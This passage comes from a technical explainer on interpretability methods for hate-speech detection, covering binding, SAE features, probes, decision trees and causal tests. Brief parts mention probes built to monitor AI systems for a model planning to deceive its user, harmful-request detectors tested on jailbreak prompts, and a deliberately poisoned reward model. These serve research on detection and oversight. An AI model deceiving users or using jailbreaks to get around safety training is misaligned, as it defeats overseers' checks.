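The direction for Danes is M₁Danes in the direct claim and M₂M₁Danes in the report, so a network that worked this way would represent a claim differently from a report of it. Wattenberg and Viégas did not find this exact scheme in earlier work and suggest looking for it in real networks.

Adding several statements together still loses track of which description belongs to which subject. "Danes are stupid and dentists are wonderful" is hateful under the definitions used here, while "Danes are wonderful and dentists are stupid" is not. If the network adds the statements, both sentences give M₁Danes + M₁dentists + M₂stupid + M₂wonderful. The sum records that Danes are a subject and that "stupid" is a description, but not whether "stupid" describes Danes.

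### Echo features and missing relations

If a network uses matrices to combine vectors, an SAE should find several directions for the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. In their idealized case, activations have the form x + Ay, and both x and y draw on the same m concepts. A good SAE would find 2m features, one for each concept in each position, or 3m for lists of three.

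Echo features would help someone building a hate detector, because a feature for "Danes as the target" is more useful than one for "Danes." But someone who finds only the feature for Danes as the subject might wrongly conclude that the dictionary misses half the texts about Danes, and someone who finds both might mistake them for ordinary feature splitting. One way to check is to look for a single matrix that maps many features onto their apparent duplicates, since splitting gives no reason to expect one.

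Some relations could also be missing from the dictionary. If a network gave every pair of concepts its own direction, it would need a million directions for 1,000 concepts, far more than the roughly 64,000 features in one of Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for Qwen3-8B. Training would produce features for the common pairs but not the rare ones. Wattenberg and Viégas give the example of "inspiring architecture," where each word might be common enough to have a feature but the combination might not. Similarly, a dictionary might have a feature for insults aimed at a large, often discussed group but none for the same insults aimed at a small one.

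### Why a good detector may be bad at steering

Echo features could also explain why the best direction for detecting a concept is sometimes a poor one for steering, which means changing the model's output by changing its activations. Wattenberg and Viégas illustrate this with toxicity. They imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to each activation:

new activation = t + As

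Here t is the current token's activation and s is the previous token's. If the direction v represents toxicity in the current word, Av represents toxicity in the previous word. A probe trained on the last token of each prompt, which might be a harmless function word, could learn to use only Av.

Suppose the toxicity of the model's next word is 0.8 times the strength of v plus 0.2 times the strength of Av, and both strengths are 1. Removing Av lowers the probe's score to zero but lowers the toxicity only from 1 to 0.8. Removing v lowers the toxicity to 0.2 but doesn't change the probe's score. Someone who judged the two interventions by the probe would therefore choose to remove Av, even though removing v reduces toxicity more.

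The layer is hypothetical, but Sakata and colleagues measured a gap of this kind for the directions that link items to their parent categories. For organisms, these directions identified the right parent 80% of the time in Qwen3 14B, but changing the activation along them made the model favor a chosen new parent only 12% of the time. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 90% and 65%. Echo features are one possible cause. Another is that the model also holds the same information in a form that the intervention doesn't reach.

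Suppressing a feature that reliably detects hateful posts may therefore do little to reduce hateful output, and a failed attempt at steering doesn't show that the feature is a bad detector.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection

In 1988, long before language models, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks are inherently limited in how well they can express structured relations, such as who loves whom. Many replies proposed ways to bind vectors together.

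Paul Smolensky responded in 1990 by multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, which gives a table called an outer product. For x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1), the table has a single 1 in the top right corner. Swapping x and y moves it to the bottom left, so the table preserves the order. Anyone who knows y can multiply the table by it to recover x. Outer products also solve the problem with Danes and dentists, because adding the tables for "Danes, stupid" and "dentists, wonderful" gives a different result from adding the tables for "Danes, wonderful" and "dentists, stupid".

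The disadvantage is the table's size, since two vectors of 4,096 numbers each give a table of almost 17 million. Some later schemes compress the table back to the original length, for instance with circular convolution, and recover the parts approximately. Others use long vectors of zeros and ones, shuffle one of them, and combine the two by XOR.

These schemes show that vectors can represent relations, so the objection is wrong about what is possible. The studies that Wattenberg and Viégas review disagree about whether trained networks use such schemes. One found largely negative results for CLIP, while another found signs of such structures in an older type of network. Wattenberg and Viégas also cite evidence that language models compute the XOR of pairs of features. If models do this, the policy that bans insulting a protected group and praising a hateful figure might have its own direction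 in the activations, even though no weighted sum of its parts can express it.

### Binding identifiers

Networks can also link two tokens by giving them the same label. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models do this. They gave LLaMA 30B short texts, such as one in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. In their account, the activation for "Alice" is a vector for Alice plus a vector for "first pair," and the activation for "France" is a vector for France plus a matching "first pair" vector. To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the country with the same label.

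They tested this by estimating the average difference between the labels for the first and second pairs. Adding this difference to one activation and subtracting it from the other swaps the labels without changing the names or countries. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

| Change | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
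| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' labels | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's labels | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length to both | 97% | 100% |

Swapping the labels reverses the model's answers, and swapping both sets restores the original answers, which is strong evidence that the model uses the labels. The labels also partly carry over between tasks. With three pairs, the model answered correctly 88% of the time using the task's own labels, 71% using labels from a task about colored shapes, and 31% using random vectors. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

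Such labels are difficult for a detector based on features. In "Danes are stupid and dentists are wonderful," the first label would link "Danes" with "stupid" and the second would link "dentists" with "wonderful." Swapping the adjectives leaves the pooled features the same, because there are still two groups, two descriptions and two of each label. To tell which description goes with which group, a detector has to compare the labels on different tokens, which the sums, trees and rules described so far don't do. A feature for "first pair" would also be useless on its own, since it has nothing to do with hate. Wattenberg and Viégas add that the labels could be effectively random from one text to the next, in which case an SAE might find no features for them.

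*Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) later traced the labels to a small subspace that records the order in which items appear. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found that Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B use something like a grid when a text mentions several relations for each person. One direction records which person a word belongs to, and another which relation. If a text describes where Sean and then Jose were born and now live, Jose's current city is at position (2, 2). Shifting an activation along one of these directions made the model favor the answer from the neighboring cell, while random changes had little or no effect.

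Order becomes less reliable in long texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists of statements such as "Ann loves pie." In lists of 20 statements, position explained only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behavior for items in the middle. The models also found the answer through the word in the question or through a direct pointer to the answer. Combining the three mechanisms predicted the models' next-token probabilities with 95% agreement. A detector that matched insults to groups by order alone would probably do worst in the middle of a long post.

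### Testing reversed sentences

Living in a city isn't the same as attacking someone, so tests with reversed roles are more directly relevant to hate. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, compared the activations for sentences such as these:

- "The lawyer saved the author."
- "The author was saved by the lawyer."
- "The author saved the lawyer."

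In all four models tested, including Llama 2 7B, the first sentence was closer to the third, which reverses the roles, than to the second, which keeps them. People judged the first sentence to be more similar to the second. Averaging the activations over all tokens gave much the same result as using only the last token's activations.

Similarity depends on the whole activation, so the role could still be recorded in a small part of it. The team therefore trained linear classifiers to decide whether two sentences had the same roles. Accuracy was mostly below 60% for activations, but reached 79% for one of BERT's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

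The classifiers may have missed information that the activations contain. Suppose the activation's value along one direction is 1 when the lawyer is the rescuer and −1 when the author is. Subtracting one sentence's value from the other's gives 0 if the roles match, and 2 or −2 if they don't. No single threshold separates 0 from both 2 and −2, so a linear classifier could fail even though the role is easy to read from each sentence's activation separately. This may not fully explain the low scores, because a similar classifier did well on the attention heads.

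Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, avoided this problem by training probes to read the role from one sentence at a time. They were interested in monitoring AI systems, where a model planning to deceive its user calls for a very different response from a user planning to deceive the model. Their test sentences used pairs such as doctor and nurse in several grammatical constructions, including active and passive.

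They also tested a sparse code that rebuilds part of the activation from up to 16 directions. Each direction tends to make the model produce one particular word. The table shows how often a linear probe correctly identified the role at the end of the sentence (chance is 50%).

| What the probe read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
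| Part of the activation outside the sparse code | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 16 random dimensions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Sparse code | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The activations clearly contain the role, and the sparse code loses nearly all of it. Probes that could multiply parts of the activation together did no better on the code, so a tree would be unlikely to help. An SAE might preserve more, because directions of this kind account for only 6% to 7% of the variance in activations, compared with at least 65% for the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. The study didn't test SAEs, so the result is a reason for caution about sparse codes, but it doesn't show how much the ones in this reference lose.

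The near-perfect scores also depend on testing the probes on the same words they were trained on. When the team trained probes on some word pairs and tested them on another, accuracy fell to between 59% and 64% at the word whose role was in question. At the end of the sentence, it fell to 28%, well below chance, which the team attributes to the test setup.

Matrix binding is one possible explanation for the poor transfer. Reversing the doctor and the nurse changes Ax + By by (A − B)(doctor − nurse), while reversing a driver and a passenger changes it by (A − B)(driver − passenger). These changes can point in unrelated directions, so a probe for one pair may not work for the other. If the same vector were added to every target instead, a probe should transfer well. This suggests that a hateful-content probe trained on insults to some groups may fail to detect when other groups are the targets.

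The study also found a gap between detecting roles and steering them. In Gemma 3 12B, pushing the activation along a direction for "doctor as the one who acts" made the model more likely to name the doctor, and pushing the other way made it less likely. But the effect was about the same whether the doctor or the nurse had acted in the sentence, so the edit changed the answer without changing how the model distinguished the two sentences. Because a separate check of the editing method failed on all three models, the edits may have been too weak to affect the roles themselves.

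### Relations between word meanings

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, studied a different kind of relation, between the meanings of two words. They trained probes to recognize synonyms, antonyms, broader terms (dog → animal), narrower terms (dog → beagle) and unrelated pairs. The probes read activations averaged over short prompts such as "Consider A and B together."

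In the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes recognized 98% of antonyms, 84% of narrower terms, 75% of broader terms and 74% of synonyms. Averaged activations can therefore retain a good deal of information about relations, but these results don't show that they retain roles. The dataset never contained the same pair in both directions, so a probe could have relied partly on which words tend to appear in each category.

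Diera and Scherp also removed or added small sets of SAE features. The signals for narrower and broader terms were both easy to strengthen, but the signal for broader terms was hard to remove, unlike the one for narrower terms, perhaps because more features carry it. They measured these effects on the probe's output, not the language model's, so the features may be useful for detection but not for steering.

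### SAEs that multiply features

An ordinary SAE rebuilds an activation by adding up features, so it has no way to represent what two features mean together unless it learns a new feature for the combination. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, give the example of "Starbucks," whose meaning isn't the sum of "star" and "coffee." Their SAE keeps the usual encoder but adds products of features to the decoder:

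x̂ = c + sum of fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ × sum of fᵢfⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ × sum of fᵢfⱼfₖgᵢⱼₖ

Here d is the direction for a single feature, b for a pair, and g for a group of three, and the λs control how much the products count. Because a dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, all the products share a small number of dimensions, often around 64, rather than each pair having its own learned direction.

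Across four language models, the best single PolySAE feature for a classification task had an F1 about 8 points higher on average than the best ordinary SAE feature. The gain was only about 3 points on Gemma 2 2B, the largest model. The tasks included topics, professions and sentiment, but not hate. Koromilas and colleagues suggest that the products absorb some of the variation due to context, leaving individual features more focused.

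The products also seem to capture more than which features often occur together. How strongly two features interacted had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often they were active on the same token. But when GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 of the pairs with noticeable interactions, only 12% scored above 0.9 for matching the combined meaning of their features. Steering gives less direct evidence. Adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" made GPT-2 Small mention the Keystone pipeline, but the experiment did not add the direction for their product.

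Products would be useful for the policy on insults and praise, which a sum of two products can express:

protected group × insult + hateful figure × praise

Products of features don't represent who does what to whom, because mayor × immigrants equals immigrants × mayor. A product can indicate that contempt and immigrants occur together, but only a feature for immigrants as the target can distinguish the two sentences about the mayor.

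*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) proposes that networks have two codes in the same activations, one for which concepts are present and one for how they combine. Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on OpenLLaMA-3B together with extra components that use weighted sums and products of its features. This reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3% compared with an ordinary SAE.

Most of the benefit seems to come from the weighted sums. Measured by how much the reconstruction distorts the model's predictions, the error fell by 50.9% with the sums alone, 8.6% with the products alone, and 51.9% with both. This is weak evidence for a separate code for relations, since an ordinary SAE also uses a weighted sum. The features for combinations were also hard to interpret, because the texts on which they were most active usually just contained words like "that" or a closing parenthesis.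 These products are also symmetric, so they don't record who attacks whom.

### Rules about statements

A more direct approach is to recover whole statements from the activations before applying a rule. Dai and colleagues describe "propositional probes," which use binding labels to extract logical statements. Applied to hateful content, the output could look like this:

- despises(mayor, immigrants)
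- stupid(Danes)
- says(mayor, stupid(Danes))

A rule could then flag an attack only if it targets a protected group and the writer states it directly. This rule would distinguish between the two sentences about the mayor and the immigrants, and between the direct and reported claims about Danes.

This would be relational in a stronger sense than a decision tree, because the rule refers to whoever fills a role instead of checking whether certain features are present. It would also need probes for each kind of attack and a way to recognize when one statement is nested inside another. Most research on binding uses very short texts with only a few people or objects, so it is unclear how well such probes would work on real posts, where writers often leave the target implicit or refer to it only as "they."

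## Testing whether a representation captures the concept

A detector can score well on hateful posts because it captures hate, because the test set is easy, or because the hateful posts in one dataset happen to contain more swearing. Four kinds of test help distinguish these explanations: comparing the detector with simpler ones, trying it on contrasting and unfamiliar texts, rebuilding it from scratch, and changing the activations it reads.

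### Comparing detectors on equal terms

A fair comparison gives every detector the same training texts, test texts and pooling over tokens, and sets every threshold on separate validation data. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) uses a similar design to evaluate linear probes, SAE probes, attention probes and probes based on similarity to each class's average. All but the attention probes pool the tokens before scoring.

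If each detector differs from the next in only one respect, the differences in their scores have clear meanings:

| Detector | Compared with | The difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE feature | One feature from an untrained dictionary | Training the SAE |
| Sum of several features | One feature | Adding features |
| Logistic regression on the same features | Sum with positive weights | Learned and negative weights |
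| Logistic regression on on-off features | Logistic regression on strengths | Thresholds |
| Tree | Logistic regression on the tree's on-off features | Relations |
| Linear probe on raw activations | Logistic regression on all SAE features | What the SAE loses or adds |

Comparing the tree with the regression isolates the effect of relations only if the regression's on-off features use the same thresholds as the tree. If the tree tests the insult feature at 0.5 and 3, the regression needs an on-off feature for each threshold. If the regression then matches the tree, the concept may still be relational, but the data give no reason to prefer a tree.

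Researchers can easily forget to include an untrained dictionary as a baseline. In *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), the best single SAE feature for Gemma 3 4B averaged 0.891 accuracy on four text classification datasets, while a single feature from a dictionary that required no training reached 0.837.

Small differences in accuracy may also be due to chance. Suppose a tree and a sum disagree on 60 of 1,000 test texts, and the tree is right on 36 of them. The tree's accuracy is 1.2 points higher, but if each disagreement were equally likely to favor either one, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time.

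### SAE features against linear probes

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared classifiers trained on SAE features with classifiers trained on raw activations. It used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet is happy, and took Gemma 2 9B's activation on the last token of each text. It trained five kinds of classifier on the raw activations, including logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The SAE classifiers were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 features whose mean strength differed most between the two classes.

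The team measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. AUC needs no threshold, and chance is 0.5. They then simulated a practitioner who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. When SAE probes were among the options, the practitioner picked them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC was slightly lower than without them. SAE probes also brought no overall improvement when training data were scarce, when one class was rare, or when the team randomly flipped some of the training labels.

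Pooling changed the picture for a while. The table shows how often SAE probes beat the alternatives.

| SAE probe reads | Other classifiers read | SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Each feature's maximum over the text | Last token | 19.6% |
| Whichever of the two does better on validation data | Last token, or all tokens through attention pooling | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent advantage disappeared once the other classifiers were also given the whole text. The paper's two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, had argued in an earlier blog post that probing was a real use for SAEs. They reversed that conclusion after strengthening the baselines.

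The same problem affects the positive result from Gallifant and colleagues, since their linear probe read only the last token. They attribute the conflicting findings to differences in pooling, layers and datasets between studies. Kantamneni and colleagues also tried on-off features like those in Gallifant's study on their own datasets, but these didn't help significantly.

One of Kantamneni and colleagues' results does favor single features. It comes from CoLA, a dataset of sentences that people labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical. In a sample of these sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single SAE feature matched the majority vote considerably more often than logistic regression on raw activations did, although the two were about equally accurate overall. The regression had probably learned some of the annotators'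 mistakes. Labels for hateful content are often noisy too, so a detector that matches them less closely isn't always worse.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a test that is closer to hate detection. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts to recognize harmful requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The jailbreaks and harmless instructions in the test prompts were different from those in the training prompts.

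The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new datasets. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data, but around 20 features together could. These were nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind but did worse than the linear probe on the new datasets. Fine-tuning the SAE on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

The linear probe benefited somewhat from the SAE. While inspecting its features, the team noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison. Without that step, the linear probe might have relied on question marks and done worse on the new datasets.

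Smith and colleagues had expected SAE features to do well because they thought of harmful intent as a simple logical expression of a few basic concepts, such as danger, violence and profanity. They list several possible reasons for the failure: harmful intent may not be such an expression, the SAE may lack the right features or represent them poorly, or it may represent accidental cues just as well as the real ones.

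All three teams read the SAE features with weighted sums, so these studies don't show how well a tree would have worked. A tree might help if the problem was a missing relation. But the weighted sums in the DeepMind study fitted the familiar prompts almost perfectly and failed on unfamiliar ones, and a more flexible readout can easily widen that gap.

Detectors that use SAE features sometimes outperform linear probes. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) studied a deliberately poisoned reward model (reward models score answers by how much people should prefer them). Detectors that used SAE features far outperformed linear probes and other detectors that used raw activations. A new hate detector therefore needs its own comparison with a linear probe.

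### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept most of the negative results but argue that these concern only tasks in which the researcher names the concept in advance, such as detection and steering. They argue that SAEs are more useful when the researcher doesn't yet know which concept matters, for example when asking what makes people click on a headline.

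They suggest that SAE probes lose at detection because a reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activation. The claim about information is true, but it isn't enough to determine which detector works better. An SAE encoder sets weak features to zero, so a weighted sum of features can separate some texts that a weighted sum of raw activation values can't. With limited data, the benefit of a more convenient form could also outweigh a small loss of information.

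Their case for discovery is stronger. In the headline study they describe, researchers selected SAE features that predicted clicks and had a language model describe each one. The researchers could then check a description such as "mentions economic inequality" by labeling headlines directly. Because this check doesn't use the feature, an unreliable feature does less harm here than in a detector.

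A team studying hate could use features in the same way to examine its labels. If a profanity feature predicts the "hateful" label much better than any feature for protected groups, the annotators may have been labeling rudeness. Knowing this would be useful even if the team then used a linear probe as its detector.

Ordinary probes can also lead to such discoveries. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature for punctuation that separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82. The AI texts tended to end in a period and the human texts in a space. Running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text also showed that the probe responded mostly to punctuation. Peng and colleagues acknowledge two other objections: detection and steering may be the more important problems, and the distinction between known and unknown concepts may not fully explain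 the results, since some newer studies report success with known concepts.

### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair consists of two similar texts with different labels, such as "Danes are stupid" and "It's nonsense to say that Danes are stupid." HateCheck has many sentences of this kind. Counting a pair as correct only if the detector labels both sentences correctly gives information that balanced accuracy doesn't:

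| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Flags any insult near a protected group | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 25% |
| Labels each sentence correctly 80% of the time, independently | 80% | 64% |

A score near 0% means that the detector consistently ignores whatever distinguishes the sentences.

A tree could still pass by treating any sentence with "nonsense" as harmless. Including "It's nonsense to say that Danes are clever" tests for this, because there the word helps express the insult. Contrast pairs made from the same template should also all be in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, a tree can learn the template and appear to capture the contrast.

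### New languages, groups and datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues also tested detectors on eight tasks where the test texts differed systematically from the training texts. Logistic regression on raw activations generally held up better than SAE features. In one task, an SAE feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French. The feature wasn't active on the French phrase.

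An insult feature that works only in English could cause more errors in a decision tree than in a sum. On a French insult, the sum loses only that feature's contribution. A tree that tests the feature first sends every French insult down the branch for texts without insults, where later tests may check for something unrelated.

Gallifant and colleagues found more moderate drops in performance when they trained toxicity detectors on English and tested them on other languages. Training on the test language consistently worked best. An English result alone is therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform on posts in Russian or Chinese.

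*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi et al., 2026) examines why concept directions fail in new contexts. One of its tasks uses toxic and benign statements about eight groups, including women, Mexicans and people with physical disabilities. The paper distinguishes two causes of failure. A direction may rely on something that merely accompanies toxicity in the training data, or the model may represent toxicity differently for different groups.

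Their method, CARE, learns one direction that all groups share and a correction for each group:

score = (w₀ + w_g) · x + b

Here x is the activation, w₀ is the shared direction, w_g is the correction for group g (at right angles to w₀), and b is an offset. For a group that wasn't in the training data, the detector uses only w₀, with its own offset.

The main test changes the link between group and label. For example, 90% of the training statements about Danes might be toxic, compared with 10% of those about Swedes, with equal numbers of statements about each group. A detector that flags every mention of Danes would then be 90% accurate. If the test data reverse the two percentages, its accuracy falls to 10%. Across toxicity, harmful requests and grammatical number, CARE was more robust to such changes than standard probes or methods that force a single direction to work for every group.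 Its shared direction also transferred to new groups and datasets.

A decision tree can similarly test for the group first and then use different features in each branch. These branches are justified if the model represents insults to Danes and Swedes differently, but the tree might also learn them because the training labels were unbalanced. Reversing the imbalance helps distinguish these explanations, and leaving one group out of training shows how the tree handles a group it has no branch for.

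### Retraining the dictionary

Retraining the SAE with a different random seed, which sets its starting weights, may not reproduce the features in a tree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds. It counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a feature whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original's. On average, features reappeared about 75% of the time. The two studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules, so the 30% and 75% figures aren't directly comparable.

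Even 75% isn't reassuring for a large tree. The table shows how often all of a tree's features would reappear in a new SAE if each did so independently:

| Features in the tree | Each reappears 75% of the time | Each reappears 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (depth 2) | 42% | 86% |
| 7 (depth 3) | 13% | 70% |
| 31 (depth 5) | 0.01% | 20% |

The average combines many stable features, which reappeared in nearly every SAE, with a smaller group of unstable ones, which reappeared in almost none. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for predicting the next word. Because unstable features were active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable ones, but the effect was still much smaller. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9%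 of them, compared with 11.3% of the stable ones.

Someone building a tree could therefore train several SAEs and use only features that appear in nearly all of them. This might exclude a feature for an unusual spelling of a slur, but the tree would be easier to reproduce.

Although the unstable features' individual directions changed, together they covered much the same part of the activation space each time, so they weren't simply noise. A weighted sum can partly adapt by combining the new directions, but a tree tests one feature at a time and may need several splits to approximate what used to be a single test. A linear probe on raw activations avoids the problem because it doesn't use a dictionary.

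Similar accuracy doesn't show that two detectors use the same features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of features strictly matched after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Yet single features detected concepts about equally well whatever the amount of training data.

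### Resampling the texts and changing the wording

The choice of labeled texts can also change a tree, as the invented example with slurs and quotations showed. To measure this, a researcher can draw 100 random samples of the training texts, with replacement, and build a tree from each. The researcher can then check how often the trees give a test text the same label, and how often they use the same features in the same roles. If the labels agree 97% of the time but the first feature often differs between trees, the detector is dependable but its structure is poor evidence about the concept.

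Even with a fixed dictionary and a fixed tree, harmless changes in wording can affect the result. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, added up to five adjectives to nouns in sentences such as "This is a shovel." Typically, 20% to 60% of the features active on the noun switched off, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The more adjectives were added, the more features switched off.

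Some of this loss is unavoidable in SAEs that keep a fixed number of features per token, because a new feature has to displace an old one. But other designs showed similar losses. Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce feature absorption, did too, so absorption is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Bolik and colleagues also looked at the values the encoder computes before setting weak features to zero. Many of the lost features had been active at earlier layers. About 80% of these now had values close to zero on the noun itself, rather than strongly negative ones. A tree whose thresholds are just above zero, like the one for biological weapons, could be sensitive to such small changes. Pooling might help if the same feature is active elsewhere in the text.

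This suggests a simple test for a hate detector. We can add a neutral word to each test sentence, which should not change the label, and count how often the label changes anyway. For example, "our bus" could become "our red bus".

### Does the language model use the relation?

A tree can pass all of these tests without describing anything the language model does. The tree predicts human labels, and the model may arrive at its own judgment in another way. Testing this requires an intervention:

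1. Ask the model whether a post is hateful, and record the log-odds of "yes" against "no".
2. Find the features that the tree tests on that post.
3. Remove one of them from the activation by subtracting its strength times its direction: x′ = x − fd.
4. Let the model finish its computation from x′, and record the log-odds again.
5. Repeat this with random features of similar strength.

Subtracting one feature leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE can't reconstruct. If the feature is active on several tokens, the researcher has to remove it from all of them.

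To test a relation, the researcher needs to compare the effect of a feature in different contexts. In the tree for slurs and quotations, the quotation feature matters only if there is a slur. Here are some invented results that would fit this tree:

| Post | Log-odds of "yes" | After removing the quotation feature | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted slur | −1 | 2 | +3 |
| Quoted song title, no slur | −4 | −4 | 0 |

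If the change in log-odds were +3 in both posts, the quotation feature would have the same effect with or without a slur, as in a weighted sum. Measuring the change in probabilities instead could make this flat effect look like a relation, because moving from −1 to 2 in log-odds raises the probability of "yes" from 27% to 88%, while moving from −4 to −1 raises it only from 2% to 27%.

Random features are an important control because almost any change to an activation can affect the output. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* replaced its selected features with 200 random ones, and the selected features corrected two of the reward model's problems much better than the random ones did. Researchers should also check that the intervention does not change unrelated judgments, such as whether a post is about sports. Ghosh and colleagues describe a standard test, RAVEL, that scores both whether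 an intervention changes the intended attribute and whether it preserves others.

An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) separately measures how well a classifier can read a concept from a chosen part of the activation (retention) and how well it can read the concept from the rest (leakage). For gender and profession in BERT, logistic regression found a part with excellent retention but a lot of leakage, while another method found a different part with equally good retention and little leakage.

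Removing a slur feature may fail to change the model's judgment because other parts of the activation can still encode the slur. A leakage test can detect this by training a new probe to recognize slurs after the removal. If the probe succeeds, the failed intervention doesn't show that the model's judgment is independent of slurs.

Le Bail and colleagues report that building the classification task into their SAE's training made its features more interpretable and increased their causal effect. For that kind of SAE, it is worth checking whether the features influence the original language model or only the added classifier.

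### Steering with a tree

Steering is another way to test a representation causally, but it is awkward to apply to a decision tree. Helff and colleagues' steering formula needs decoder directions to add to the activation. A single feature has one direction and a sum of features has several, with weights, but a tree has only thresholds and the probabilities in its leaves.

Using the directions of all the features in the tree would work poorly. A tree for "slur, but not quotation" contains both features, but adding the quotation direction should make the text less hateful. The tree also doesn't show which small change would raise its predicted probability, because that probability stays the same until some feature crosses a threshold.

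A researcher could instead follow the path to a particular leaf, strengthening the features it requires and weakening those it excludes. For example, they would raise the quotation feature above its threshold to move an unquoted slur to the leaf for quoted slurs. But the right edit depends on which leaf the text starts at, and several leaves can have the same label, so the experiment tests the choice of edit as well as the tree.

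Detection and steering also need separate scores, since a good detector can be bad at steering. Karlekar and colleagues report probe accuracy for detection and a likelihood ratio for steering. Suppose that after the intervention, the average log-probability per token is −2.0 for the original continuation and −1.5 for the opposite one. The ratio of original to opposite is e^(−0.5) = 0.61, and a value below 1 means the opposite continuation is now more likely per token. Researchers should also report the ratio before the intervention, since the opposite continuation may already have been more likely.

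### A checklist for published claims

The evidence a paper needs depends on what it claims.

If the claim is that **a detector recognizes hateful content**, check that:

- the paper gives its definition of hate and describes the negative examples
- a linear probe had access to the same tokens and the same training texts
- the team chose features, depth and thresholds without looking at the test set
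- each category has enough positive examples for the reported differences to mean something
- the results include contrast pairs and at least one new dataset, group or language
- the scores in the text, tables and averages agree with each other

If the claim is that **the concept needs a relational representation**, also check that:

- the tree beats logistic regression on the same on-off features
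- a tree with only a few features still has an advantage
- no weighted sum is equivalent to the published rule
- the same relation appears after resampling the texts and retraining the SAE

If the claim is that **the language model itself uses the relation**, also check that:

- the team changed activations and measured the model's output, not just a probe's score
- the effect of one feature depends on another when measured in log-odds
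- random features had a much smaller effect
- the paper tests for leakage before interpreting an intervention that did nothing
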